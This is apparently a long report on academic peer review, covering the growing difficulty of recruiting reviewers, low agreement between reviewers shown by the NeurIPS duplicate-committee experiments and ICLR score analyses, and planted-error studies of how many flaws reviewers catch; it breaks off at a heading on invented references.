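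Silverchair owns and sells ScholarOne, so it has a commercial interest in journals spending more on finding reviewers. About one in four scholarly articles published worldwide passes through ScholarOne, which makes its data unusually broad. But its averages could shift simply because journals joined or left, so it helps to look at studies that follow individual journals over time.

*Recruitment of reviewers is becoming harder at some journals* (Fox, Albert and Vines, 2017) examined invitations to review at six journals in ecology and evolution. At four of them, the share of invitations that produced a review fell from an average of 56 percent in 2003 to 37 percent in 2015. The other two, *Evolution* and *Methods in Ecology and Evolution*, showed no decline, though their records covered fewer years. *It is becoming increasingly difficult to find reviewers* (Zupanc, 2023) found no increase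 in the number of invitations needed to find reviewers at the *Journal of Comparative Physiology A* between 2014 and 2021. The one clear change was that late reviews arrived further past their deadlines.

Those studies end before the recent surge in submissions. In *Decreasing Reviewer Engagement Trends at Two STFM Journals*, Morley, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tracked 16,905 invitations to review from two family-medicine journals up to April 2026. At *Family Medicine*, 71 percent of invited reviewers agreed to review in 2010, 42 percent in 2025 and 38 percent in early 2026. At its sister journal, *PRiMER*, agreement fell from 74 percent in 2016 to 43 percent in 2025 and to 20 percent in early 2026.

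People who agreed to review also became less likely to finish, with completion across the two journals falling from 90 percent in 2010 to 82 percent in 2025. The 74 percent for early 2026 may be too low, since some reviewers may still have been working on their reports. *Family Medicine* needed roughly 1.6 invitations for each completed review in 2010 and 2.9 in 2025. The trend matches Silverchair's, but the journal still needs considerably fewer invitations than the ScholarOne average.

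### A real shortage, or the same people asked too often?

Editors often blame their difficulty finding reviewers on reviewer fatigue, meaning that they ask the same people so often that those people stop agreeing. Pellicori, in *The Growing Demand for Peer Review*, quotes a colleague's refusal: "I receive too many review requests and cannot accept all of them." Asking other people could solve much of the problem if fatigue is the main cause, but it will help much less if too few qualified people have time to review.

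Kovanis and colleagues concluded that biomedicine had more potential reviewers than it needed. The supply exceeded demand by 249 percent when they counted everyone who had co-authored a paper in 2015, and by 15 percent when they counted only that year's first and last authors. If the work had been split equally, each person would have done between 1.4 and 4.2 reviews a year.

The study calculated these surpluses by assuming that everyone in the pool would review as often as people who log their reviews on Publons, who are probably keener than average. It also treated reviewers as interchangeable, but a co-author who ran the statistics for a cancer trial may not be able to judge whether the treatment made biological sense. The study shows there were enough authors to share the work, but an editor needs someone who understands the particular paper and is willing to review it.

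Fox and colleagues tested the fatigue explanation. People whom a journal invited six times in one year agreed to review 40 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for people invited once. But most people received only one invitation, and the average number per person did not consistently rise, because the journals had found new reviewers as submissions increased. When they excluded everyone whom a journal had invited more than once in a year, willingness to review still fell by a similar amount. They concluded that fatigue was probably not the main cause, and suggested that grant writing and administration were taking more of researchers' time.

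Their data did not include requests from other publishers, though, which may cause much of the fatigue. Austrian social scientists received an average of 16.7 review requests in 2019, according to a survey in *The political economy of academic publishing*, but any one journal might have sent them only one. They wrote about 7.6 reviews each and spent a little over seven hours on each review, or about 55 hours a year.

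Silverchair's figures point to both problems. Its reviewer pool grew by 54 percent between 2018 and 2025, while invitations more than doubled, so the average person in the pool received at least 30 percent more of them. The acceptance rate halved over the same period, which offset most of the increase in invitations. If invitations had exactly doubled, reviewers would have accepted only about 2 percent more in 2025 than in 2018. The true increase was probably larger, given how much reviewing grew in Asia, but the number of accepted invitations clearly grew far less than the pool did. The pool may have grown partly because editors who receive more refusals have to invite more people.

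Silverchair says that journals struggle to target the right reviewers as well as to motivate them. The methods editors use most to find reviewers have the lowest acceptance rates, and people who already have a relationship with the journal or editor accept most often. Fox and colleagues noticed a similar pattern at six journals. Editorial assistants sent the invitations at three of the four journals where recruitment got harder, while editors wrote their own at the two where it did not. With so few journals this could be a coincidence, and the two groups also served somewhat different fields. Even if personal contact does help, editors would find it hard to use more of it, because each editor knows a limited number of people and has probably asked most of them already.

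In the Publons survey, researchers' most common reasons for refusing to review were that the paper lay outside their expertise and that they were too busy with their own research. Matching papers to reviewers better would reduce the first kind of refusal but do little about the second. The evidence suggests that there are enough researchers to review the world's papers, but too few who are willing, have the right expertise and are known to editors. Editors could find more reviewers in Asia, where researchers are more likely to accept invitations, though many would need time to gain experience.

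### When nobody is available

In a survey of 139 editors of Australian journals, 55 percent called finding reviewers a significant or very significant challenge, and some described sending 30 or more invitations to get two reviews, according to Open Forum's *How peer review lost the plot*. Kochetkov, who studies science policy, waited ten months for a journal's comments on a manuscript. The editor had obtained only one review.

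At least one journal has started rejecting papers because it has nobody to review them. On December 1, 2026, Turner published a journal's letter rejecting a bioinformatics paper that Turner had co-written (*Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*). The journal said that submissions had risen dramatically and that its reviewing capacity "has not been able to keep pace". The letter did not criticize the paper. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for another journal in the previous six months and was declining more requests than ever.

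A single letter doesn't show how common this is. Statistics on desk rejections don't help much either, because they combine papers that editors judged too weak with papers for which they did not expect to find reviewers. The difference matters to authors, because someone whose paper is rejected for lack of reviewers has no reason to improve it before sending it elsewhere.

### Reviewers who hand the work to AI

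Other reviewers accept the invitation and give part of the job to a language model. Silverchair reports that 53 percent of reviewers use AI for reviewing tasks, most of them without guidance from the publisher. This figure covers uses ranging from correcting the grammar of a finished report to writing the whole report, which affect the quality of review very differently.

Pangram, the AI detector that Gartenberg and colleagues used at *Organization Science*, classified 21 percent of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated, according to the commercial site Manusights (2026). That would be about 16,000 of the 76,139 reviews. Few of these are likely to be false alarms, because at its tested error rate Pangram would have wrongly flagged fewer than 80 reviews even if people had written all of them.

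A detector can identify whether a model wrote a review, but not whether the reviewer read the paper. Some of these reviewers may have studied the submission carefully and asked a model to turn their notes into a report, while others may have uploaded the file and pasted in the result. The organizers received a complete review either way, so the number of reviews no longer indicates how much time experts spent reviewing. If a human review takes five hours and each of these 16,000 took only one, ICLR got about 317,000 hours of human work instead of the 380,000 its review count would suggest.

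## How far reviewers agree with one another

Two experts can read the same paper carefully and reach opposite verdicts. The more often this happens, the more a decision depends on who reviewed the paper. Researchers measure agreement by comparing separate reviews of the same work. NeurIPS has also twice had two committees decide independently on a sample of its papers.

### Measures of agreement

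Suppose two reviewers score the same five papers out of ten. The first gives 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the second gives 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. They rank the papers identically, and the second reviewer's scores are always two points lower, so the scores have a correlation of 1, the highest possible. But an editor who accepted every paper scoring above 5 would accept three using the first reviewer's scores and only one using the second's.

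The intraclass correlation (ICC) counts that gap as disagreement. It is the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between papers. In the example, each paper's two scores are 2 points apart, which gives a within-paper variance of 2. The papers' average scores have a variance of 2.5, but within-paper variation alone would produce 1 of that, leaving 1.5 for real differences between papers. The ICC is therefore 1.5/(1.5 + 2), or 0.43.

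An ICC also falls when the papers are similar, an effect statisticians call range restriction. Reviewers who give every paper a 7 or an 8 never differ by more than a point, but their ICC can be close to zero because the papers differ so little.

For yes-or-no verdicts, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two reviewers each accept 30 of 100 papers, and they agree on 15 acceptances and 55 rejections. They agree on 70 papers in total, but two people choosing at random at those rates would agree on 58 on average. Kappa is the number of agreements above chance divided by the maximum possible number above chance, which here is (70 − 58)/(100 − 58), or 0.29.

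### NeurIPS 2014

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the program chairs of NeurIPS 2014, split their reviewers and area chairs into two committees and had both independently judge 170 papers picked at random from the 1,678 submissions. The area chairs knew which papers were duplicates, but the reviewers did not. Four papers dropped out, leaving 166. Cortes and Lawrence analyzed the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

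| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9 percent. Both rejected most papers, so they were bound to agree often. For an author with an accepted paper, a more useful figure is how likely the other committee was to reject it.

That figure follows from the split rate. Suppose each committee accepts a share *a* of *N* papers and they split on a share *d*. Together they issue 2*aN* acceptances, and each split paper accounts for exactly one of them. So

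*share of accepted papers that the other committee rejects = dN/(2aN) = d/(2a)*

The two NeurIPS committees accepted 43 and 44 papers, an average of 26.2 percent, and disagreed on 25.9 percent. About 49 percent of the accepted papers, or 0.259/(2 × 0.262), would have been different if NeurIPS had used the other committee.

If two committees had accepted papers at random, each with an acceptance rate of *a*, they would have disagreed on 2*a*(1 − *a*) of the papers, or 38.7 percent, and each would have rejected 74 percent of the papers the other accepted. Both percentages were about a third lower for the real committees, which is equivalent to a kappa of 0.33.

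Among the experiment's 166 papers, half of those accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. Some accounts put the share at 60 percent, including John Langford's 2015 post for Communications of the ACM. That figure combines the experiment's 26 percent split rate with the acceptance rate of the whole conference, which Langford put at 22 percent (0.26/(2 × 0.22) is 0.59). But the formula needs both rates to come from the same papers, and the committees in the experiment accepted 26 percent. The sample was small, though. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a rerun would keep between 38 and 64 percent of accepted papers, so the true rejection rate could still be as high as Langford's figure.

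### NeurIPS 2021

The program chairs repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference had grown more than fivefold. They duplicated 10 percent of the 9,122 submissions (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). They assigned two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers to each duplicated paper, then divided them at random between the two copies. This time nobody on the committees knew that a paper was a duplicate. When the first reviews went out to authors, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under review.

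| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 462 |
| Authors withdrew the paper | 118 |

The two committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers (23.0 percent), compared with 35.1 percent expected by chance. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, and 203 of these 401 acceptances (50.6 percent) were for papers that the other committee rejected.

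These figures count the withdrawn papers as agreement. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) leaves them out, which raises the split rate to 26.6 percent and the acceptance rate to 26.2 percent, both almost identical to the 2014 figures. The conference's growth therefore did not make its decisions noticeably less consistent, although the 2014 sample was too small to rule out a modest change.

After allowing for chance, the committees agreed about as well on rejections as on acceptances. The second committee confirmed 85 percent of the first's rejections and only about half of its acceptances, but rejections were far more common, and chance alone would have produced 77 percent agreement on rejections and 23 percent on acceptances. In both cases, agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect. In grant review, *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research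 Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed about funding on 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the top-scoring ones. Here too, some of the difference probably arises because few applications score well enough to be funded.

The committees agreed least about which papers to select for talks ("orals") or short presentations ("spotlights"), which NeurIPS reserves for the best papers. One committee chose 29 and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. The chairs' first report, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, notes that each committee rejected more than half of the other's spotlights. But when one committee recommended a paper for an oral, which happened six times, the other always accepted it as a poster.

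Area chairs had also marked decisions they would be willing to change, so Beygelzimer and colleagues could work out what would have happened if the conference had accepted fewer or more papers.

| Papers counted as accepted | Acceptance rate | Split rate | Split rate by chance | Accepted papers the other committee rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 5.4% | 5.9% | 89% |
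| Without the posters that chairs would downgrade | 16.0% | 20.3% | 26.9% | 63% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 23.0% | 35.1% | 51% |
| With the rejections that chairs would upgrade | 34.4% | 29.4% | 45.1% | 43% |

Beygelzimer and colleagues report a split rate of 5.8 percent for the first row, but their counts, 48 of 882 papers, work out to 5.4 percent. Committees at a stricter conference disagree on fewer papers because they accept so few, but a larger share of the acceptances depends on which committee reviews the paper.

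After NeurIPS released its decisions, the program chairs took the papers on which two committees had disagreed and showed each committee's area chairs and senior area chairs what the other had written. In 48 percent of responses, they said the paper was borderline and could have been accepted or rejected. In 45 percent they stood by their own decision, and in 7 percent they thought the other committee was right. Responses covered only 99 of the 203 papers, and the people who answered may have been the more diligent ones. Some disagreements were not close calls. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions.

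The experiment could have overstated disagreement because authors knew about both copies, and some put more work into answering the reviews of the copy that had scored better. For 50 papers, they commented only on that copy. However, only two of those 50 were accepted, so this can't explain most of the 203 split decisions.

### Subjective scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence used the roughly 6,000 review scores from 2014 to estimate where the disagreement came from. They treated each score as the sum of three parts:

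*score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper*

The variance in reviewers' scores had three parts: 1.28 came from opinion that reviewers shared, 0.24 from how lenient each reviewer was, and 1.27 from opinion that other reviewers did not share. Leniency made up only 9 percent of the total, and about half of the remaining variance was unshared opinion, so correcting for leniency would leave most of the disagreement in place.

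Reviewers could agree on a score and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence compared scores with each paper's citation count seven years later, as a rough test of whether the scores identified important work. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Reviewers' confidence in their assessments predicted citations better, with a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers.

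Scores did weakly predict citations for rejected papers, with a correlation of 0.22 among the 680 that Cortes and Lawrence could trace. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Range restriction may explain some of the difference between accepted and rejected papers, because accepted papers had already passed a cutoff based largely on these scores and so varied less. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, since a sound paper on an unfashionable topic may get few.

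### Journals and grant agencies

Reviewer agreement is also low outside machine learning. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single reviewer was 0.34. Studies that reported kappa instead averaged 0.17. If two reviewers each recommend half of the manuscripts they see, a kappa of 0.17 means they agree on 58.5 percent of them, compared with 50 percent by chance.

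The true intraclass correlation between reviewers is probably lower than 0.34. Larger studies found less agreement, which suggests that small studies were more likely to be published if they found high agreement. A second method, which gives large studies more weight, produced an average of 0.23. Agreement did not differ significantly between disciplines or decades, and hiding authors' names from reviewers made no clear difference.

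Grant reviewers disagree about as much. In *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon had new reviewers evaluate 150 proposals to the National Science Foundation. They concluded that in a large proportion of cases, funding depended on which reviewers the agency happened to select. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2017) cites more recent studies that estimate the reliability of a single reviewer at 0.19 to 0.23.

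In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques, and the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal. One of the investigators explained in Hamilton (2018), *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that part of the problem was that reviewers who found similar numbers of weaknesses gave different scores.

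However, NIH had eventually funded all of those applications, some at once and others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that reviewers can rank strong proposals, but because of this severe range restriction, it does not test whether they can tell strong proposals from bad ones.

Range restriction may also explain an apparent exception. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, reported very high agreement among reviewers of a European Union fellowship program. They measured how far each score lay from the average for the same proposal, and most proposals scored well. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, measured both the closeness of scores and the intraclass correlation (ICC) in about 89,000 reviews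 from four Norwegian funders. The funder whose reviewers' scores were closest together had the lowest ICC, 0.18, because its applications barely differed in score.

Across the four funders, the ICC for a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Hesselberg and colleagues found little evidence that particular kinds of reviewers were causing the disagreement. Removing every reviewer's general leniency or strictness would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5 percent. Specialists in an application's subject disagreed more than other reviewers, perhaps because they notice more to disagree about or because funders send them the hardest applications. Training reviewers or choosing more expert ones may improve their reports in other ways, but is unlikely to bring their scores much closer together.

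### How many reviewers a reliable score needs

Averaging several reviews cancels out some of the individual opinion. If single reviews have a reliability of *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *n* reviews:

*R = nr/(1 + (n − 1)r)*

If a single review has a reliability of 0.34, the average Bornmann and colleagues found, three reviews combined have a reliability of (3 × 0.34)/(1 + 2 × 0.34), or about 0.61. Researchers often treat 0.75 as good reliability. The table shows how many reviewers are needed to reach 0.75, or a stricter 0.9, for three estimates of a single review's reliability. The lowest, 0.19, is an estimate for ICLR 2027.

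| Single review | Two reviews | Three reviews | Five reviews | Reviews needed for 0.75 | Reviews needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 6 | 18 |
| 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 11 | 31 |
| 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 13 | 39 |

No large conference could come close to obtaining even 18 reviews per paper. At that rate, ICLR would have needed about 351,000 reviews for its 2026 submissions, 4.6 times as many as it got. The formula also assumes that reviewers err independently, but adding reviewers does not correct mistakes they all make.

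The formula suggests that NeurIPS reviews in 2014 were less reliable than Cortes and Lawrence's half-and-half estimate implies. If single reviews correlated at 0.5, averages of three should have correlated at 0.75. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55, which Cortes and Lawrence considered consistent with their estimate. By the formula, that corresponds to about 0.29 for a single review, much closer to the figures from journals and grant agencies. Huang uses the same method for NeurIPS 2021 and gets 0.26 to 0.32, depending on whether each committee had four reviewers or three.

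Reviewers on the same committee may influence one another. A statistical model that uses only their final scores will treat an opinion they came to share as a property of the paper, even if a second committee would not have shared it. Such influence would help explain why Cortes and Lawrence's simulation predicted that a rerun would keep about 62 percent of accepted papers, when the real committees kept only half.

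Bornmann and colleagues describe a trial of grant review that produced much higher agreement. A few highly expert readers each assessed every proposal in their subfield, for a small payment. With an average of 4.3 readers, reliability reached 0.88. That figure is for ratings of the applicants, whose track records may be easier to agree on than their proposals. These readers could compare proposals directly, but had to read far more than an ordinary reviewer.

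### Estimates since 2021

No machine-learning conference seems to have run a two-committee experiment since 2021. In October 2026, Huang still described the two NeurIPS experiments as the only direct measurements. Newer estimates use the review scores that ICLR publishes. Researchers can fit a statistical model to these scores and simulate what a second committee would have decided.

Using 134,912 reviews from ICLR between 2017 and 2025, Huang estimated that two committees would reach different decisions on 20 to 25 percent of papers that reached a decision, with no clear trend over time. But the method probably underestimates disagreement. When Huang tested it against NeurIPS 2021, assuming four reviewers per paper, it predicted disagreement on 21.9 percent of papers, and the actual rate was 26.6 percent.

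Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, found a clear decline in reviewer agreement using only the scores given before any discussion. In their model, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 for ICLR 2023 to 0.19 for ICLR 2027. If the conference had accepted the top 32 percent of papers on these scores, a second set of reviewers would have accepted 56 percent of those same papers in 2023 and 47 percent in 2027, compared with 32 percent by chance.

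Careless reviewing does not seem to explain the decline, at least up to 2025. Scores for the same paper were no further apart than before, but papers had become harder to tell apart by score. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of scores that marked a clear acceptance fell from 12.0 to 7.8 percent, and by 2025 six in ten scores were either just above or just below the cutoff. Arbuzov and colleagues cannot tell whether a smaller share of papers was outstanding or reviewers had become reluctant to give high scores.

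Arbuzov and colleagues attribute most of the sharper drop in 2027 to a different cause. ICLR replaced its six-level scale with a four-level one, and papers had received an average of only 3.1 reviews by November 6, compared with about 3.9 the year before. With so few reviews and levels, many papers tie at the cutoff. Restoring the 2026 average would take about 33,000 more reviews and, in the simulation, would recover only about half of the loss.

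The 2027 data cover 40,458 papers with public scores and exclude about 2,200 that authors withdrew or organizers desk-rejected. Even with those included, the total is far below the unofficial count of 60,000 submissions, which may have included abstracts that authors never followed with a full paper.

Huang's results are compatible with those of Arbuzov and colleagues, because Huang used final scores and neither study found a trend in them. Reviewers' first impressions of ICLR papers have become less informative, but whether the conference's decisions have become less consistent depends on what happens during discussion.

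### Whether discussion helps

Discussion brings scores closer together. Among ICLR 2025 papers that reached a decision, the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper rose from 0.15 before authors' replies and discussion to 0.33 afterward. Reviewers raised 30 percent of their scores and lowered only 1.5 percent, and those who had scored a paper well below the other reviewers were especially likely to raise their scores.

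Reviewers' scores may move closer together during discussion because authors have cleared up misunderstandings, or merely because reviewers defer to one another. A second committee can help distinguish these explanations, because reviewers who have learned something true about a paper should also move closer to an independent group that has discussed it. At NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely rose, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it.

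Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement in simulated NIH panels using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, which is no better than chance. The narrow range of applications makes this result more extreme than it would be in ordinary grant review.

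Arbuzov and colleagues simulated ICLR reviewers changing their scores in the usual way but learning nothing new about the papers. For 2025, the share of accepted papers that would rank in the top 32 percent if a great many reviewers scored them fell from 61.3 to 57.7 percent, so closer scores after a discussion are weak evidence of a better decision. The simulation does not show that discussion made ICLR's decisions worse, because it leaves out the correction of mistakes that sometimes happens in real discussions.

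### Whether disagreement is useful

Some scholars see low agreement as a sign of healthy review. Bornmann and colleagues cite Bailar's argument that reviewers who agree too much are probably too alike, which makes some of them redundant. They also cite Langfeldt's argument that a panel may disagree because its members hold a wide range of informed views about what makes research good. An editor who asks a statistician and a surgeon to review the same trial wants them to notice different things.

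Reviewers notice different things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a study of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found that only about 3 percent of criticisms overlapped between pairs of human reviewers. This variety is useful to an author revising a paper, because a second reviewer mostly raises problems that the first did not.

The defense is weaker for decisions. If reviewers contribute different information and an area chair combines it well, the combined judgment should be much steadier than any single review. The NeurIPS experiments compared these combined judgments, and half of the acceptances still changed. Hesselberg and colleagues draw a comparison with thermometer readings, which are good enough to use if they differ by 0.3°C but not if they differ by 3°C, even if there is a good reason for the difference.

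Nearly half of the area chairs' responses at NeurIPS described the disputed paper as borderline, and swapping one borderline paper for another does a conference little harm. The swap matters much more to the authors, especially students and junior researchers who have few other publications to show an employer. Inconsistency can also protect unusual work. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers make mistakes, it may be better for them not to make the same ones every time. A good paper that one committee misjudges can be accepted by the next, although each attempt requires another set of reviews.

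Neither argument covers disputes about whether a paper is correct. Area chairs at NeurIPS 2021 reported that in some of the cases where the two committees disagreed, one had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. The program chairs rejected four papers for fatal flaws even though one of each paper's two committees had accepted it, in one case recommending it as a spotlight.

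## How many errors reviewers catch

Reviewers who agree that a paper is sound may all have missed the same mistake. Researchers have measured how often reviewers miss errors by planting some in manuscripts, sending the manuscripts out for review and counting how many the reviewers reported.

### Planted errors

The best-known experiments took place at medical journals. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious report of a migraine drug trial containing 10 major and 13 minor errors and sent it to all 262 reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 reviewers who replied found about a third of the major errors on average, and 68 percent of these reviewers did not notice that the results didn't support the paper's conclusions.

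Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned reports commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. The team hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports, but neither measure affected how many weaknesses the reviewers found.

Schroter, Black and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, and described it in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008). They inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of clinical trials and sent the reports to the reviewers one at a time. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each report, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about predatory publishing.

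| Experiment | Reviews | Major flaws planted | Average found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 | 3.4 | 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, paper 1 | 418–522 | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, paper 2 | 418–522 | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, paper 3 | 418–522 | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

Reviewers may notice more errors than they report, because someone who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to list its other faults. But at the *BMJ*, reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported fewer errors than those who did, so this cannot explain all the errors that went unreported.

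The *BMJ* reviewers also knew they were taking part in a study, which could have made them either more careful or less. Godlee and colleagues included a group who did not know, and found no significant differences between any of their groups. If anything, the *BMJ* averages may be too high, because only 48 percent of the eligible reviewers agreed to take part, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who continued.

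All three experiments are old and come from medicine. No planted-error study of human reviewers seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, when researchers were running such tests on AI systems instead. It is therefore unclear whether reviewers at, say, a machine-learning conference today would also catch a quarter to a third of planted errors.

### Whether training helps

The *BMJ* experiment also tested reviewer training, and Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) had reported those results earlier in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a control group got no training. On the second paper, two to three months later, the workshop group found on average 2.96 of the nine major errors, the home-study group 3.14, and the control group 2.13.

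About six months after that, the trained reviewers were no longer significantly better after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for how well each group did at the start. To keep the benefit of roughly one more error caught per review, a journal would probably have to repeat the training often. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback with 616 reviewers. It found no overall effect on the quality of reports, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a modest one. None of these studies tested longer training. Schroter and colleagues point to earlier research in which people with extended training in statistics and epidemiology wrote better reviews, but such people may differ from other reviewers in many other ways.

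### What several reviewers catch between them

Most papers get more than one review, so one reviewer may catch a flaw that another misses. If each of *n* reviewers has a probability *p* of finding a flaw, and their chances are independent, then

*probability that at least one finds it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With *p* at 0.3, close to the experimental results, three reviewers find a given flaw with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. If a paper had nine flaws, they would miss about three on average and find all nine only about 2 percent of the time.

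Even this is optimistic, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose a reviewer has a 55 percent chance of finding an easy flaw and a 5 percent chance of finding a hard one, and half of all flaws are hard. A single reviewer still finds 30 percent on average, but extra reviewers now add less.

| Reviewers | Every flaw equally hard to find | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
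| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 60% |
| 10 | 97% | 70% |

Ten reviewers would find nearly all of the easy flaws but only 40 percent of the hard ones. It would take 45 reviewers to have a 90 percent chance of catching a particular hard flaw. In the extreme case where every reviewer misses the same flaws, the share of flaws caught stays at 30 percent however many people read the paper.

Real reviewers raise different points. Kim and colleagues report a 3 percent overlap between pairs of human reviewers. By a looser measure, the second reviewer raised about a quarter of the points that the first had made. Neither figure shows that reviewers miss flaws independently, because a flaw that everyone overlooks does not appear in any review. Kim and colleagues also found that about a quarter of the criticisms from AI reviewers had no counterpart in the human reviews. Where those criticisms were valid,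 up to three experts had overlooked the same problem.

### Flaws that reviewers tend to miss together

*BMJ* reviewers caught biased randomization more often than any other error. In biased randomization, a trial assigns patients to treatments in a way that could make the groups differ from the start. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who recommended rejection spotted it. A trained reader can find this error in a sentence or two of the methods section. Reviewers were much worse at catching errors related to the study's context, which are probably harder to spot without knowing the setting or the earlier research.

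Missing information is similarly hard to catch, because the reader has to think of something that is not on the page. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI systems. Together, the systems caught 93 of the errors. In all seven that they missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Human reviewers did not take this test, but they face the same difficulty.

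Reviewers may also check less carefully when they like the result. Emerson and colleagues sent each of 210 reviewers at two orthopedics journals one of two versions of a trial report, which differed only in whether the treatment appeared to work. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by the science editors' association EASE, reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference. They also gave the identical methods a higher score in the positive version. If a welcome finding makes every reviewer a little less critical, adding a third reviewer will help less than the formula predicts.

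Other flaws lie outside the manuscript, in the data, the code or the sources it cites. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent just under two hours on a paper, according to figures in the systematic review of interventions. Checking that 50 references exist, at a minute each, would take nearly half of that time, and the reviewer would still have to check whether they supported the paper's claims. A reviewer with a few hours will sensibly spend them on the argument and the methods, and the paper's other two reviewers will do the same.

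### Tests of whole journals

In an experiment reported in 1982, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted 12 articles to the leading psychology journals that had published them 18 to 32 months earlier. Each article came from a different journal and was by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments. Peters and Ceci replaced the researchers' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognized a paper. The nine papers that nobody recognized went through review, and the journals rejected eight of them, often citing serious flaws in the methods.

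Peters and Ceci's experiment cannot show whether the original reviewers missed serious flaws or the new ones objected to flaws that were not serious. They also did not resubmit comparable papers under prestigious names as a control, so they could not separate prejudice against unknown institutions from ordinary inconsistency among reviewers.

The sample of nine papers is also small. The journals normally rejected about 80 percent of submissions. If each resubmitted paper had the same chance of rejection, there was a 44 percent chance that the journals would reject at least eight of the nine. If the journals had been as consistent as NeurIPS, where a second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted, the chance would have been only 2 percent. The result suggests that the second verdicts were only weakly related to the first, but prejudice is only one possible reason.

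For *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013), published in *Science*, the journalist John Bohannon sent versions of a fabricated study of a cancer drug to 304 open-access journals that charge authors to publish. The paper had errors that any competent reviewer should have noticed, including a graph that contradicted the claim it was meant to support. Of the 255 journals that reached a decision, 157 accepted it.

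That 62 percent is weak evidence about journals in general. Bohannon took many of the targets from a list of suspected predatory publishers, which collect fees and provide little or no review, and he sent nothing to subscription journals for comparison. He also didn't submit a sound paper, so some of the journals that rejected the fake might have rejected anything from an unknown author.

Only 106 journals showed any sign of having reviewed the paper, and most of the comments concerned layout and language. Reviewers pointed out scientific problems at just 36 journals, and editors at 16 of those accepted the paper anyway. Most acceptances came from journals where nobody had examined the science, which is a different failure from an expert reading a paper and missing its flaws.

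### Invented references

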